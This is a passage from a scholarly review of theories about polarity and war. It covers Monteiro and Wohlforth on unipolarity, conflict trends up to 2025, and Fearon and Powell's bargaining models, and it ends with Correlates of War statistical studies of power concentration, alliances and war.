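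If the unipole tries to keep borders, alliances and the distribution of power as they are, which Monteiro calls defensive dominance, war can start in two ways. A small state may arm because it can't be sure that the unipole will stay moderate. The unipole may then attack before the weapons are ready, because it could no longer coerce the state once it had them. Or a small state may test how much change the unipole will accept and guess wrong. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990 believing that the United States would let him keep it. After Iraq's defeat, his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore". Serbia's leaders made a similar mistake over Kosovo in 1999. They hoped for Russian support, but Russia eventually pressed them to accept NATO's terms.

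Under offensive dominance, the unipole tries to change things in its favour, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Saddam seems to have expected France or Russia to prevent the invasion. France, Russia and China all opposed it at the United Nations but did little to stop it. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country had nuclear weapons. A war to prevent one country from getting nuclear weapons can therefore encourage others to get them sooner.

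The unipole can also disengage from other regions. Monteiro thinks this would keep it out of wars only if it withdrew from every region completely, because a partial withdrawal would leave small states unsure of its intentions. Major powers in the abandoned regions could then fight each other. Wohlforth also feared American withdrawal, so he and Monteiro nearly agree on this point. The United States has not tried disengaging, so there is no record to check. The closest example is the Kargil War of 1999, which India and Pakistan fought partly while the United States was busy in Kosovo. Monteiro says his theory would have predicted the timing, but he also notes that Pakistan had begun planning the operation years before.

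In a roundtable on Monteiro's book (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues 2015), Michael Beckley objected that small states want nuclear weapons mainly because of their neighbours, however many great powers there are. He said that no country had begun a nuclear weapons programme since 1991, and that Iraq, Iran and North Korea had all started theirs during the Cold War. Syria, whose suspected reactor Israel bombed in 2007, may be an exception. Beckley also thought that a unipole has less reason to attack small states than the Cold War superpowers had, because a defiant small state could then threaten a superpower's prestige, which made distant places matter more.

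The timing of the nuclear programmes is a problem for Monteiro's argument, but unipolarity may still have made existing programmes more urgent. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, three years after the invasion of Iraq.

### Counting the years at war

Monteiro also compared the three kinds of system, using the Correlates of War dataset, which starts in 1816. His unit is the great-power year, so 1900 counts eight times because he lists eight great powers that year. The last row below, added here, divides his count of wars by calendar years.

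| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| Wars per calendar year | 25% | 7% | 18% |

The ranking depends on the baseline. Monteiro's measure divides by the number of great powers, so a year of war fought by one of eight counts as an eighth of a year, while a year of war fought by a sole great power counts in full. This is reasonable for measuring how often a typical great power fights. Calendar years are better for measuring how often a great power goes to war somewhere in the system, and by that measure the multipolar period was the worst. It had a new war involving a great power about every four years, compared with every five and a half years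 under unipolarity and every fifteen under bipolarity.

The 59% figure also depends heavily on two wars. The thirteen years are 1991, 1999 and every year from 2001 to 2011, so Afghanistan and Iraq account for eleven. Wohlforth (2012), reviewing the article, called the measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan.'" He pointed out that both invasions soon became campaigns against insurgents on behalf of recognised governments. Counting only the years of fighting between states reduces the total to four years in 22, or 18%, the same as the multipolar figure.

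Monteiro seems to have counted Cold War conflicts differently, leaving out the Soviet war in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989. His fourteen years of war under bipolarity are too few to include it as well as the American wars in Korea and Vietnam. Adding it would raise the bipolar figure from 16% to about 28%, which narrows the gap but is still less than half the unipolar figure of 59%.

Wohlforth's larger objection was that unipolarity was the most peaceful system ever. As evidence he cited the number of wars, the number of people they killed, the chance that any given state was at war, the size of armed forces relative to the economy, and a person's chance of dying in organised violence. Monteiro had already written that it was difficult to say how much polarity had to do with the fall in deaths, and that part of the fall might reflect the American choice to build forces that lose few soldiers.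 Wohlforth conceded that his 1999 argument worked only if the United States chose to stay engaged, and that it had covered only conflict among major powers.

Monteiro warned that the fighting would go on for as long as American power remained preponderant. By his counting rule, the United States stayed at war every year until it left Afghanistan in August 2021, which brings the total to 23 years out of 32. But the last ten of those 23 years mostly continued an old war, and the United States began no invasion on the scale of Iraq during them. That fits Wohlforth's suggestion that the Iraq war might make Washington more cautious, as he thought Korea and Vietnam had.

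### Conflicts up to 2025

Wohlforth's list of measures looks weaker now than it did in 2012. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a standard source on organised violence, recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Of the 65, eight were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Thirteen were wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year, the most since 1992.

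Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) gives more than 255,000, using the same source of data. Russia's war in Ukraine caused at least 94,700 deaths, about 62% of all battle deaths. Another 76,500 people died in deliberate attacks on civilians, many of them in the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

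Uppsala counts a conflict once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year, while Monteiro's dataset requires 1,000, so Uppsala's eight conflicts between states include some fairly brief clashes. The number of states has also more than doubled since 1946, which gives more of them the chance to fight. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, 244,600 deaths is roughly 3 per 100,000. Of the 65 conflicts, 57 were not between states. Theories about great powers explain little about why the war in Sudan began, but they are more relevant to conflicts between states, which have quadrupled in two years.

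None of the eight was a direct war between two great powers on any usual count, and this part of Wohlforth's argument has held up best. Most are the kinds of war Monteiro expected. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) lists conflicts between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia, and several confrontations involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Monteiro had written in 2011 that Iran would probably keep seeking a nuclear capability and that the United States would use force against it if necessary. His footnotes mention an Israeli attack as another possibility.

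The war in Ukraine is harder for both of them to explain. Wohlforth wrote in 1999 that his argument applied less to quarrels between a second-tier state and a weaker one without close ties to the United States, which describes Russia and Ukraine fairly well. But he also wrote that the side the United States backed would win. The United States began sending Ukraine large quantities of weapons in 2022, and three years later the war was still the deadliest in the world. American leaders did not want to fight a nuclear-armed state directly, which made much of the American military lead of little use.

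Monteiro's theory allows for wars between major and minor powers, but mainly when the unipole has withdrawn or is busy elsewhere. The United States had not withdrawn from Europe, though it had left Ukraine outside its alliances. Organski's theory doesn't fit well either. Russia was dissatisfied, but it was nowhere near parity with the United States, and it attacked Ukraine rather than the leading state.

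### How many great powers there are now

These conflicts count against unipolarity only if the world was still unipolar when they happened. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that it was, because the United States had become less dominant over twenty years but was still well ahead of every other country.

In his reply, *The End of the American Era*, Joshua Shifrinson accepts that the United States is the most powerful country but argues that the evidence Brooks and Wohlforth themselves prefer points away from unipolarity. *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), the exchange printed in *Foreign Affairs*, includes the argument that a great power needs "good enough" technology in sufficient quantity rather than the best. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and is now a major producer of chips, so the American technological lead might not decide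 a war between the two countries.

The retired Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan (2023), in *Polarity Is What States Make of It*, called Brooks and Wohlforth's claims "correct but beside the point" and thought they had defined multipolarity too formally. Another objection is that they count only states and so leave out the European Union. *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) keeps the older definition of polarity as the distribution of resources, by which the system "remains closer to unipolarity than to bipolarity or multipolarity". This is a weaker claim than that the world is simply unipolar.

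Other writers reach different numbers:

- One: *Unipolarity is not over yet*, a 2024 journal article, uses a new measure of sophisticated military capabilities. The American share among major powers has fallen, but the United States is still by far the strongest. The article considers bipolarity possible and multipolarity unlikely.
- Two: Drezner, in *It's not a multipolar world*, describes the world as bipolar for the rest of this decade, with multipolarity possible later if India keeps rising.
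- Three: Motin and Mearsheimer add Russia to the United States and China.
- Many: the Stimson Center's *Red Cell* (2023) argues that the world is already multipolar and that the Ukraine war does not prove that American primacy can last.

Political leaders often say that the world is multipolar. Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar* names Emmanuel Macron, Lula da Silva and Vladimir Putin among them, and calls the idea a myth. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said in January 2025 that the single-power world after the Cold War had been an anomaly. Leaders may have their own reasons for saying so. Putin gains if other governments believe that American dominance is over, and an American government that wants to do less abroad can use the same idea to justify doing so.

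Much of the disagreement is about China. In his 2014 book, Monteiro argued that a rising state with nuclear weapons has little need to challenge the unipole militarily, as long as the unipole lets that state's economy grow and does not extend its own military dominance in the region. He expected the American lead to last on those terms. Beckley replied that China's leaders wanted to change the status quo whatever the United States did, above all over Taiwan, and that they had raised the defence budget by 170% in a decade. Since 2018 the United States has put tariffs on Chinese goods and restricted technology sales to China, so Monteiro's condition no longer holds. It is therefore hard to tell whether China is arming because of American policy or would have done so anyway.

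Wohlforth's theory loses some support whether or not the system is still unipolar. If he is right that it is still closest to unipolar, unipolarity now includes a record number of conflicts between states, and his claim that it is peaceful must rest mainly on the absence of war between great powers. If Shifrinson is right, the rise in conflict may have come after unipolarity ended, and Wohlforth's claim that unipolarity is peaceful holds up better than his claim that it is durable. The unipolar period would then have lasted about thirty years, less than the Cold War, and Krauthammer's guess of a generation would have been close.

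## Bargaining models of war and shifting power

Theories of polarity and hegemony mostly try to identify when a government would gain from fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that a theory of war must also explain why governments fail to reach a deal. War costs both sides lives and money, so if two governments could foresee roughly how a war would end, both would do better to agree on that outcome without fighting.

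### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a territory, which they could divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. War costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, in the same units as the prize. On average, A gets *p* − *a* from fighting, so it prefers any larger share to war. B gets 1 − *p* − *b* on average, so it prefers peace as long as A's share is less than *p* + *b*. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. This is the bargaining range, and its width is the total cost of the war, *a* + *b*.

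In Fearon's example, two players have $100 to divide, and each can pay $20 for a 50% chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

Changing the odds moves the bargaining range without closing it. If war costs each side 0.1 and A has a 50% chance of winning, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A has an 80% chance, it runs from 0.7 to 0.9. B does much worse in the second case, but any settlement inside the range still gives it more than it could expect from fighting. Anarchy, the lack of a world government, doesn't close the range either. It explains why nobody stops two countries from fighting, but not why they would fight when a settlement would leave both better off.

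Fearon had to assume that leaders don't enjoy all-or-nothing gambles, though he thought Hitler might be an exception. He also had to assume that the prize is divisible. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which can't easily be divided. But governments can usually offer something else in exchange. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

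Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that an indivisible prize doesn't explain war. If A has a 60% chance of winning a war over the throne, the two countries could instead draw lots, with A given a 60% chance of winning. Both would keep the same odds and avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser could refuse to hand over the prize, so Powell treats this as a commitment problem, meaning that a party can't bind itself to keep a deal it will later want to break. That leaves two reasons why governments that weigh the losses might still go to war: private information and commitment problems.

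### What governments know and hide

If both players in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give them both that much. Fearon argued that two fully rational governments with the same information would reach the same estimate of the odds, so a disagreement must come from something only one of them knows, such as the quality of its army, how long its people would tolerate a war, or what a third country will do.

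Two states in a dispute could tell each other how strong they are, but each gains from looking stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, most historians think the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and explaining the war plan to support them would have made the plan less likely to work.

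Powell thinks this account fits some wars badly. In the 1930s the British government didn't know how much Hitler wanted, but it learned more from each German annexation. If ignorance had been the main problem, learning more should have made a settlement easier. But a few days before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Long wars are also hard to explain this way. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, by which time the two sides presumably knew each other's strength quite well.

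### When power and benefits don't match

Private information can still explain why some distributions of power are riskier than others. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) models two countries that take turns proposing a division until one accepts or attacks. Both know the odds of winning, but neither knows how much the other would mind the cost of a war. If one might prefer war to what it has now, the other must decide how much to offer. A larger concession makes an attack less likely but leaves the country offering it with less, so it will often accept some risk of war.

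Let *p* be A's chance of winning a war and *q* the share of the prize A already has. Powell calculated the chance of war when each side's cost of fighting is equally likely to be any amount from zero to the full value of the prize. It is |*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|² when the gap between *p* and *q* is at most one half, and 25% when the gap is larger.

| A's chance of winning | A's present share | Chance of war |
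|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 50% | 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 50% | 24% |

Neither equal power nor a large lead is safe in itself, because the danger comes from a mismatch between a country's power and its share of the benefits. Two equally strong countries are safe if they share the benefits equally, but not if one of them has 80%. A country with a 90% chance of winning a war is no threat if it already has 90% of the benefits, but it is a serious threat if it has only half. In these terms, Organski's dissatisfied challenger is a country whose power has outgrown its share. Powell notes that Gilpin also explained great wars by this kind of mismatch.

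The 25% ceiling depends on the assumption about costs. The finding that war doesn't happen when power matches benefits is more robust, and Powell showed that it holds for any leaders who don't seek risk. It could also explain why statistical studies of power and war had reached conflicting results, since few of them accounted for the existing distribution of benefits, though Powell had no good way to measure that either. The results also depend on the rules of the bargaining. In an earlier model by Fearon, one country presents the other with a fait accompli that it must accept or fight over, and the chance of war doesn't depend on the distribution of power.

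### Why a declining country may attack

Powell's 1996 model keeps power fixed, so a division that satisfies both countries now will still satisfy them later. Fearon showed how bargaining can fail when one country is growing stronger. The example below is a simplified version of his model in which the cost of war recurs in every period.

Suppose a declining country and a rising country divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as a year. The declining country would win a war today with probability 0.6, but fighting would permanently lower its payoff by 0.1 per period, so war now is worth 0.5 per period. If it stays at peace, it can get at most the whole prize today. From the next period on, the rising country sets the terms and offers only what the declining country could then expect from a war. The rising country might promise more, but nobody could enforce the promise.

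Whether the declining country fights depends on how much it cares about the future. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it puts on a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. Fighting today is worth 0.5/(1 − δ) in total. If its odds will fall to 0.3, a later war would be worth 0.2 a period, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2δ/(1 − δ), and the country does better to fight when δ is above 0.625. If its odds will fall only to 0.55, a later war would be worth 0.45 a period, and it fights only when δ is above about 0.91.

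| With a discount factor of 0.9 | Odds fall from 0.6 to 0.3 | Odds fall from 0.6 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of fighting now | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Most it can get from peace | 2.8 | 5.05 |
| Result | War | Peace |

The large fall in power leads to war even though neither country has misjudged the other and the rising country would give up the whole prize for a period to avoid it. War is more likely here when the countries care more about the future, because the declining country then has more to lose from a peace in which it is weaker.

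The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. Suppose the odds still fall from 0.6 to 0.3, but in six steps of 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, peace is now possible because the rising country has time to compensate the declining one. It can offer 0.95 in the first period, 0.9 in the next, and so on down to 0.7 in the sixth, then 0.2 in every later period. These offers are together worth exactly 5.0 to the declining country, the same as fighting.

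It also matters which country makes the offers. In Powell's 2006 version, the declining country makes the later ones, so it keeps whatever both sides save by avoiding war. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, the declining country fights only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points, however patient it is.

Fearon wrote that the declining country in these models fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it has no reason to fear an attack. His example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would back Slav nationalism in the Balkans and break up Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back, but everybody knew that once Russia was stronger, Austria would have little choice but to put up with a more aggressive policy. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would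 back down, so Fearon thought the fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war but didn't cause it alone. The historian A. J. P. Taylor made a stronger claim, that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

Countries can sometimes reduce the danger by giving away part of their new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European custom of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

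Powell found the same mechanism in two other situations. One is a first-strike advantage, where a country that keeps negotiating lets its opponent strike first, which shifts the odds against it. If two equal countries are dividing something worth 1, each would lose 0.1 in a war, and whichever attacks first wins 65% of the time, then each needs at least 0.55 to refrain from attacking, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubted that this alone often causes war, since the leaders of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

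The other situation is bargaining over something that brings power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1997) analyzes this problem. According to Powell, it shows that a country will give up territory piece by piece without fighting as long as each piece changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. War becomes possible when a single piece, such as a mountain pass, changes those odds greatly.

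How many wars this explains depends on how often power shifts so fast. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, write that large, rapid economic shifts are exceedingly rare. Acquiring new weapons can change a state's odds of winning a war faster than economic growth can. A small state about to acquire nuclear weapons can't credibly promise not to benefit from them, which is one reason Monteiro expected a sole great power to attack such states before they get them.

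### What more powers change

None of these models includes the number of great powers as a variable. If polarity affects war, it must do so by making information harder to share or commitments harder to keep. Extra powers could do both, but they could also make a settlement easier.

A third country most clearly affects information, because one government can know that country's intentions when its rival can't. Suppose that A and B are equally strong and that a war would cost each of them 0.1 of the value of the prize, but a third power has secretly promised to help A, which raises A's chance of winning to 0.8. A won't accept less than 0.7 of the prize. B still thinks the chances are even and won't let A have more than 0.6, so they can't agree on a division. A could reveal the promise, but B would expect A to claim such a promise whether or not it existed. The third power could remove B's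 doubt with a public treaty, but it may prefer to keep its options open.

Similarly, in July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, wanted to hide how firmly Germany was backing Austria, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war and pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, didn't see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. Two superpowers that don't depend on allies have less to hide about their alliances, though they can still hide their own strength, as Japan did in 1904.

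Uncertainty alone isn't enough to cause a war in Fearon's model. If all the governments are equally unsure what a third power will do, they should agree on the odds. Leaders who dislike risk will also accept a worse deal to avoid the gamble, which widens the bargaining range. Waltz's point that coalitions are hard to estimate therefore explains war in this model only if some governments know more than others or are worse at drawing conclusions from what they know. Fearon found the second possibility entirely plausible, but he didn't count it as a fully rational explanation. If neither condition holds, the model supports the view, held by Motin and others, that doubt makes governments cautious.

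Extra powers are also possible partners, and a partner can make up for decline. In the preventive-war example, a declining country whose odds were about to fall to 0.3 would stay at peace if an ally could bring them back up to 0.55. But the country has to believe that the ally will still be willing next year, and the ally can't bind itself either. Partners can also change sides. The Soviet Union's pact with Germany in August 1939 transformed Poland's position in a day. With several powers, the balance can therefore shift suddenly even when no country's economy or army has changed much, whereas two powers that don't need allies mostly gain and lose strength at the pace of their own growth.

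The result for two powers doesn't hold in the same form for three. Suppose any two of three equal powers would be certain to defeat the third. If all three share the prize equally, each pair holds two-thirds of it, so a pair gains from attacking whenever war would cost the two of them less than a third of the prize. Changing the shares doesn't help, because giving one pair more leaves another with less and a stronger reason to attack. For any particular war there is still a division that all three would prefer to fighting it, but no division satisfies every possible pair. A commitment problem may still prevent war, because neither member of a winning pair can promise not to turn on the other afterwards. Schweller and the theorists who thought a three-power system stable were in effect disagreeing about how much this problem matters.

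### What the models leave out

Most of this reasoning about several powers goes beyond what Fearon and Powell set out to show, since they modelled two countries at a time. Powell noted in 1996 that he had left out blocking coalitions, in which several countries combine to stop one from dominating. Some writers expect a system with many equal powers to be peaceful because of such coalitions.

The basic models also treat a country as a single person who bears the losses from its wars. Powell's 2006 article relaxes this assumption. Suppose that whichever party governs keeps 80% of what its country gets and the opposition gets 20%. The governing party has a 50% chance of staying in office if there is peace and a 90% chance if it wins a war. If the country has an even chance of winning and war destroys 10% of the prize, the governing party needs about two-thirds of the prize to prefer peace. The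 other country would rather fight than give up more than 55%, so the two sides go to war even though a settlement could leave both countries better off.

Most of these models assume that peace costs nothing, but deterring an attack can be expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to stay ready for instant retaliation indefinitely, the cost would lead either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". He thought the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work but worried that it would cost too much.

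Another criticism is that commitment problems explain the start of a war better than its end. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that none of the existing versions of this explanation meets the historian Geoffrey Blainey's requirement that a theory of war also explain peace. If a country fights because it can't trust its rival's promises, the fighting must somehow make later promises more credible, or the war would never stop. Destroying the rival's power would do this, but many wars end well short of that.

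Bargaining models may predict individual wars poorly even if they identify the right causes. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Private information is unknown to at least one of the governments, and a scholar usually knows less than either. It is therefore easier to judge whether these ideas explain much of the record by studying many disputes than by studying a few famous ones.

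## Statistical studies of wars since 1816

To study many disputes at once, scholars need a list of wars compiled by consistent rules. J. David Singer began one at the University of Michigan in 1963, a year before he and Deutsch argued that many powers are safer than two. Diehl, in *The Scourge of War*, describes Singer's Correlates of War project as the first comprehensive attempt by political scientists to collect evidence on what causes wars. Nearly all the studies below use its data.

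Singer and his colleague Melvin Small counted 93 wars between 1816 and 1965, 50 of them between states. They recorded each war's severity, or battle deaths, and its magnitude in nation-months. Magnitude is the sum of the months each participating state spent fighting. Many of the studies use magnitude, which does not directly measure deaths. Two states that skirmish for three years produce 72 nation-months, while six states that fight a very bloody war for ten months produce 60.

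### Measuring power

The project also scores every state on six measures: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A state's score is its average share of all states' totals on the six measures. Some scholars reject treating resources as power because a state may fail to turn its resources into influence. In the method's favour, Wayman cites a 1970 study of students and other citizens in Canada and Latin America, which found that a country's output and military spending predicted quite well how powerful people thought it was. But two of the six measures are of population, so the scores overstate the power of populous, poor countries. They put China ahead of the United States from the mid-1990s, when almost nobody ranked the two that way.

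Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey built a concentration index to summarise how unequal the major powers are. It is the standard deviation of the major powers' shares divided by the largest value that standard deviation could have. With *N* major powers, this equals the square root of (*S* − 1/*N*)/(1 − 1/*N*), where *S* is the sum of the squared shares. The index is 0 if all the powers are equal and 1 if one of them has everything. Wayman also used a simpler measure, the share held by the top two. The example below applies both measures to five invented major powers.

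| Shares of the five powers (%) | Concentration index | Share of the top two |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 40% |
| 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 0.18 | 55% |
| 35, 35, 10, 10, 10 | 0.31 | 70% |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.50 | 70% |

Neither column shows the number of poles. The top two powers hold 70% in both of the last two rows, though one row has two dominant powers and the other has one. The index differs between those rows, but it would be 0 for two equal powers as well as for five. Studies of concentration and war therefore test something close to polarity, but their results don't directly show whether a system of two powers is more prone to war than a system of five.

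### Concentration and war

Singer, Bremer and Stuckey (1972) measured how concentrated power was among the major powers about every five years from 1820 to 1965, and compared it with the nation-months of war in the following five years. They expected concentration to reduce uncertainty about who would win a war. This should make wars fewer and smaller if uncertainty leads governments to miscalculate, but more frequent and larger if uncertainty makes them cautious.

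They found that more concentration of power went with more war in the nineteenth century and less war in the twentieth. Over the whole period the two patterns largely cancelled out. Each century provides only about fifteen observations. One possible explanation for the reversal is that uncertainty restrained governments in the nineteenth century and misled them in the twentieth, but a theory that allows either effect is hard to use for predicting the twenty-first.

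Other scholars kept testing the index for almost four decades. Ray and Bentley (2010), in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, noted that a recent book had called it the most potent single predictor of conflict between states. They were unconvinced, because the results had been inconsistent and the theoretical arguments for a link tended to be implausible or illogical. They thought scholars needed better reasons for choosing the variables in their models, and did not blame the index itself.

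The inconsistency may arise because the relationship isn't a straight line. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that it looks like an inverted U, with wars beginning most often at middling levels of concentration and less often when power is either very evenly or very unevenly spread. This contradicts both balance-of-power theory, which expects war to become more frequent as power becomes more concentrated, and the rival theory that a preponderance of power keeps the peace. A straight line fitted to part of an inverted U can slope up or down depending on which part it covers, so sound studies of different periods could easily disagree.

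That doesn't fully explain the reversal between the centuries, however. Concentration was at its lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War, when an inverted U would predict few wars. The findings may differ because Mansfield counted how often wars began, while Singer and his colleagues measured how much fighting there was. The two world wars add little to the number of wars but a huge amount to the total fighting.

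Mansfield also split concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them. Both affected war, but the effect of each depended on the level of the other. If that is right, whether five powers are more dangerous than two depends on how unequal the powers are in each case. Mearsheimer later made roughly the same argument about balanced and unbalanced systems.

### Fewer wars, but larger ones

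Wayman's study is the most direct test of Waltz against Deutsch and Singer. He worked out his theory before looking at the data, to avoid fitting it to the results. He separated the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances, and expected that several roughly equal powers would make wars larger and that two tight blocs would make war more likely.

He called a system bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of all major-power capabilities, and multipolar otherwise. This report adds the last two rows below, which are calculated from his percentages and compare the yearly rate in each kind of system with the average for 1815 to 1965.

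| | Multipolar years | Bipolar years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the period | 34% | 66% |
| Share of wars between states involving a major power | 27% | 73% |
| Share of those wars that were of high magnitude | about 75% | about 25% |
| Wars per year (average = 1) | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Large wars per year (average = 1) | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Wars began slightly less often in multipolar years, though the difference could easily be due to chance. But a war that began in those years was three times as likely to be large, so large wars were about twice as frequent per year. Many scholars had expected the reverse. Michael Haas, for example, had written in 1970 that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars", though Wayman suspected that Haas had classified systems by impression, without saying whether polarity referred to power or alliances.

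A later study of how long wars last also goes against Haas. Nilsson (2021), in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, applied a hazards model, which estimates the chance that a war still under way will end in the next month, to wars between 1816 and 1992. He tried five measures of polarity and found that wars tended to last longer when there were more poles, though he calls this initial support. This fits Blainey's view that wars with many participants last longer partly because the two sides are more evenly matched than in a war between two states.

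Magnitude depends on both duration and the number of participants, so Nilsson's finding and Wayman's support each other. But they aren't independent, because they draw on largely the same wars. The world wars are among the large wars in Wayman's multipolar group. His measure also has a built-in bias, because a general war among eight major powers produces more nation-months than one of equal length among five, whatever caused it. Between 1815 and 1965 the number of major powers on the project's list varied from four to eight, and was highest around 1900 and in the 1930s.

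### Which years were bipolar?

Under Wayman's rule, more than half of the years he covers before 1945 count as bipolar, although most accounts treat that whole period as multipolar. He classifies 66% of his 150 years, or about 99, as bipolar. At most 20 of these came after 1945, so at least 79 of the 130 earlier years must be bipolar too. They include long stretches when Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia were all manoeuvring against each other.

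This happens because 50% is a low threshold. The top two of five equal powers already hold 40%, and in the second row of the earlier example, where the shares are a mildly unequal 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, they hold 55%. Those two could hardly ignore the other three. Yet Wayman's definition of bipolarity requires that the two strongest powers be able to do without allies, which is also the reason Waltz gave for thinking two powers safer.

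The classification also depends on which states are listed as major powers. Suppose that a sixth state, as strong as the strongest of those five, joins the list. The total rises from 100 to 130, and the top two now hold 60, or 46%. The system changes from bipolar to multipolar, although no state's strength has changed. Something similar happened when the project added Japan in 1895 and the United States in 1898, although the American economy was already the largest in the world by then. Wayman's multipolar years cluster in the period that followed.

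If every year before 1945 counts as multipolar instead, Wayman's comparison is between the first 20 years of the Cold War and all the other years. The finding about large wars would probably hold, since no Cold War conflict came near the scale of the world wars. But it would rest on a single bipolar period, in which the two strongest states also had nuclear weapons. Wayman's coding has more bipolar years, but many of them lack the feature that was supposed to make bipolarity safe. Wayman reports that the association between multipolarity and large wars weakens but doesn't reverse when he moves the cut-off points. Scholars who want more examples of true bipolarity have to look before 1816, where the data are much poorer.

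### Blocs and the trouble with counting them

To measure alliances, Wayman counted a group of major powers as one pole if they had all signed defence pacts with each other, and counted every other major power as its own pole. He then divided the number of poles by the number of major powers. With no alliances, the score would be 1. In 1955 the United States, Britain and France formed one pole. If the Soviet Union and China formed another, the five major powers made two poles, a score of 0.4. The lowest scores came just before the First World War and during the Cold War.

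These scores had almost no relation to the distribution of power. The correlation was 0.01 when Wayman measured power by the share of the top two, and 0.12 when he used the concentration index. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had argued in 1977 that smaller powers cluster around the top two when power is bipolar. Wayman thought this might be true only when power is very highly concentrated, as in the late 1940s. His result is a good reason to distrust any study that sorts whole periods into "bipolar" and "multipolar" without saying whether it means the distribution of power or the way powers cluster.

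Wayman's results on alliances and war also differ by century. In the twentieth century, when alliances among the major powers had loosened over a five-year period, less war followed than had occurred during that period, with a correlation of −0.56. In the nineteenth century, more war followed looser alliances. He suggests that as hostility rose in the nineteenth century, governments left their blocs to keep their options open, and the hostility then led to war. If so, loose alliances were a sign of rising hostility, but he had no measure of hostility to test this.

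The same problem affects the twentieth-century result. Governments that expect a war look for allies, so tight blocs may come before wars without causing them. Each century also has only about fifteen readings, so a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The −0.56 correlation only just passes that threshold, and it leaves more than two-thirds of the variation in war unexplained.

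In *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (1978) assumed that some leaders like risk and others avoid it, whereas earlier writers had in effect assumed that all leaders respond to uncertainty in the same way. He also assumed that uncertainty comes from changes in the system rather than from how many poles it has at a given moment. He measured the number of poles, their tightness (roughly, how similar the alliances of a bloc's members are) and their discreteness (how little the blocs overlap). He found no support for the existing hypotheses about polarity, but he did find that the occurrence and duration of wars in the twentieth century were closely linked to increases in tightness.

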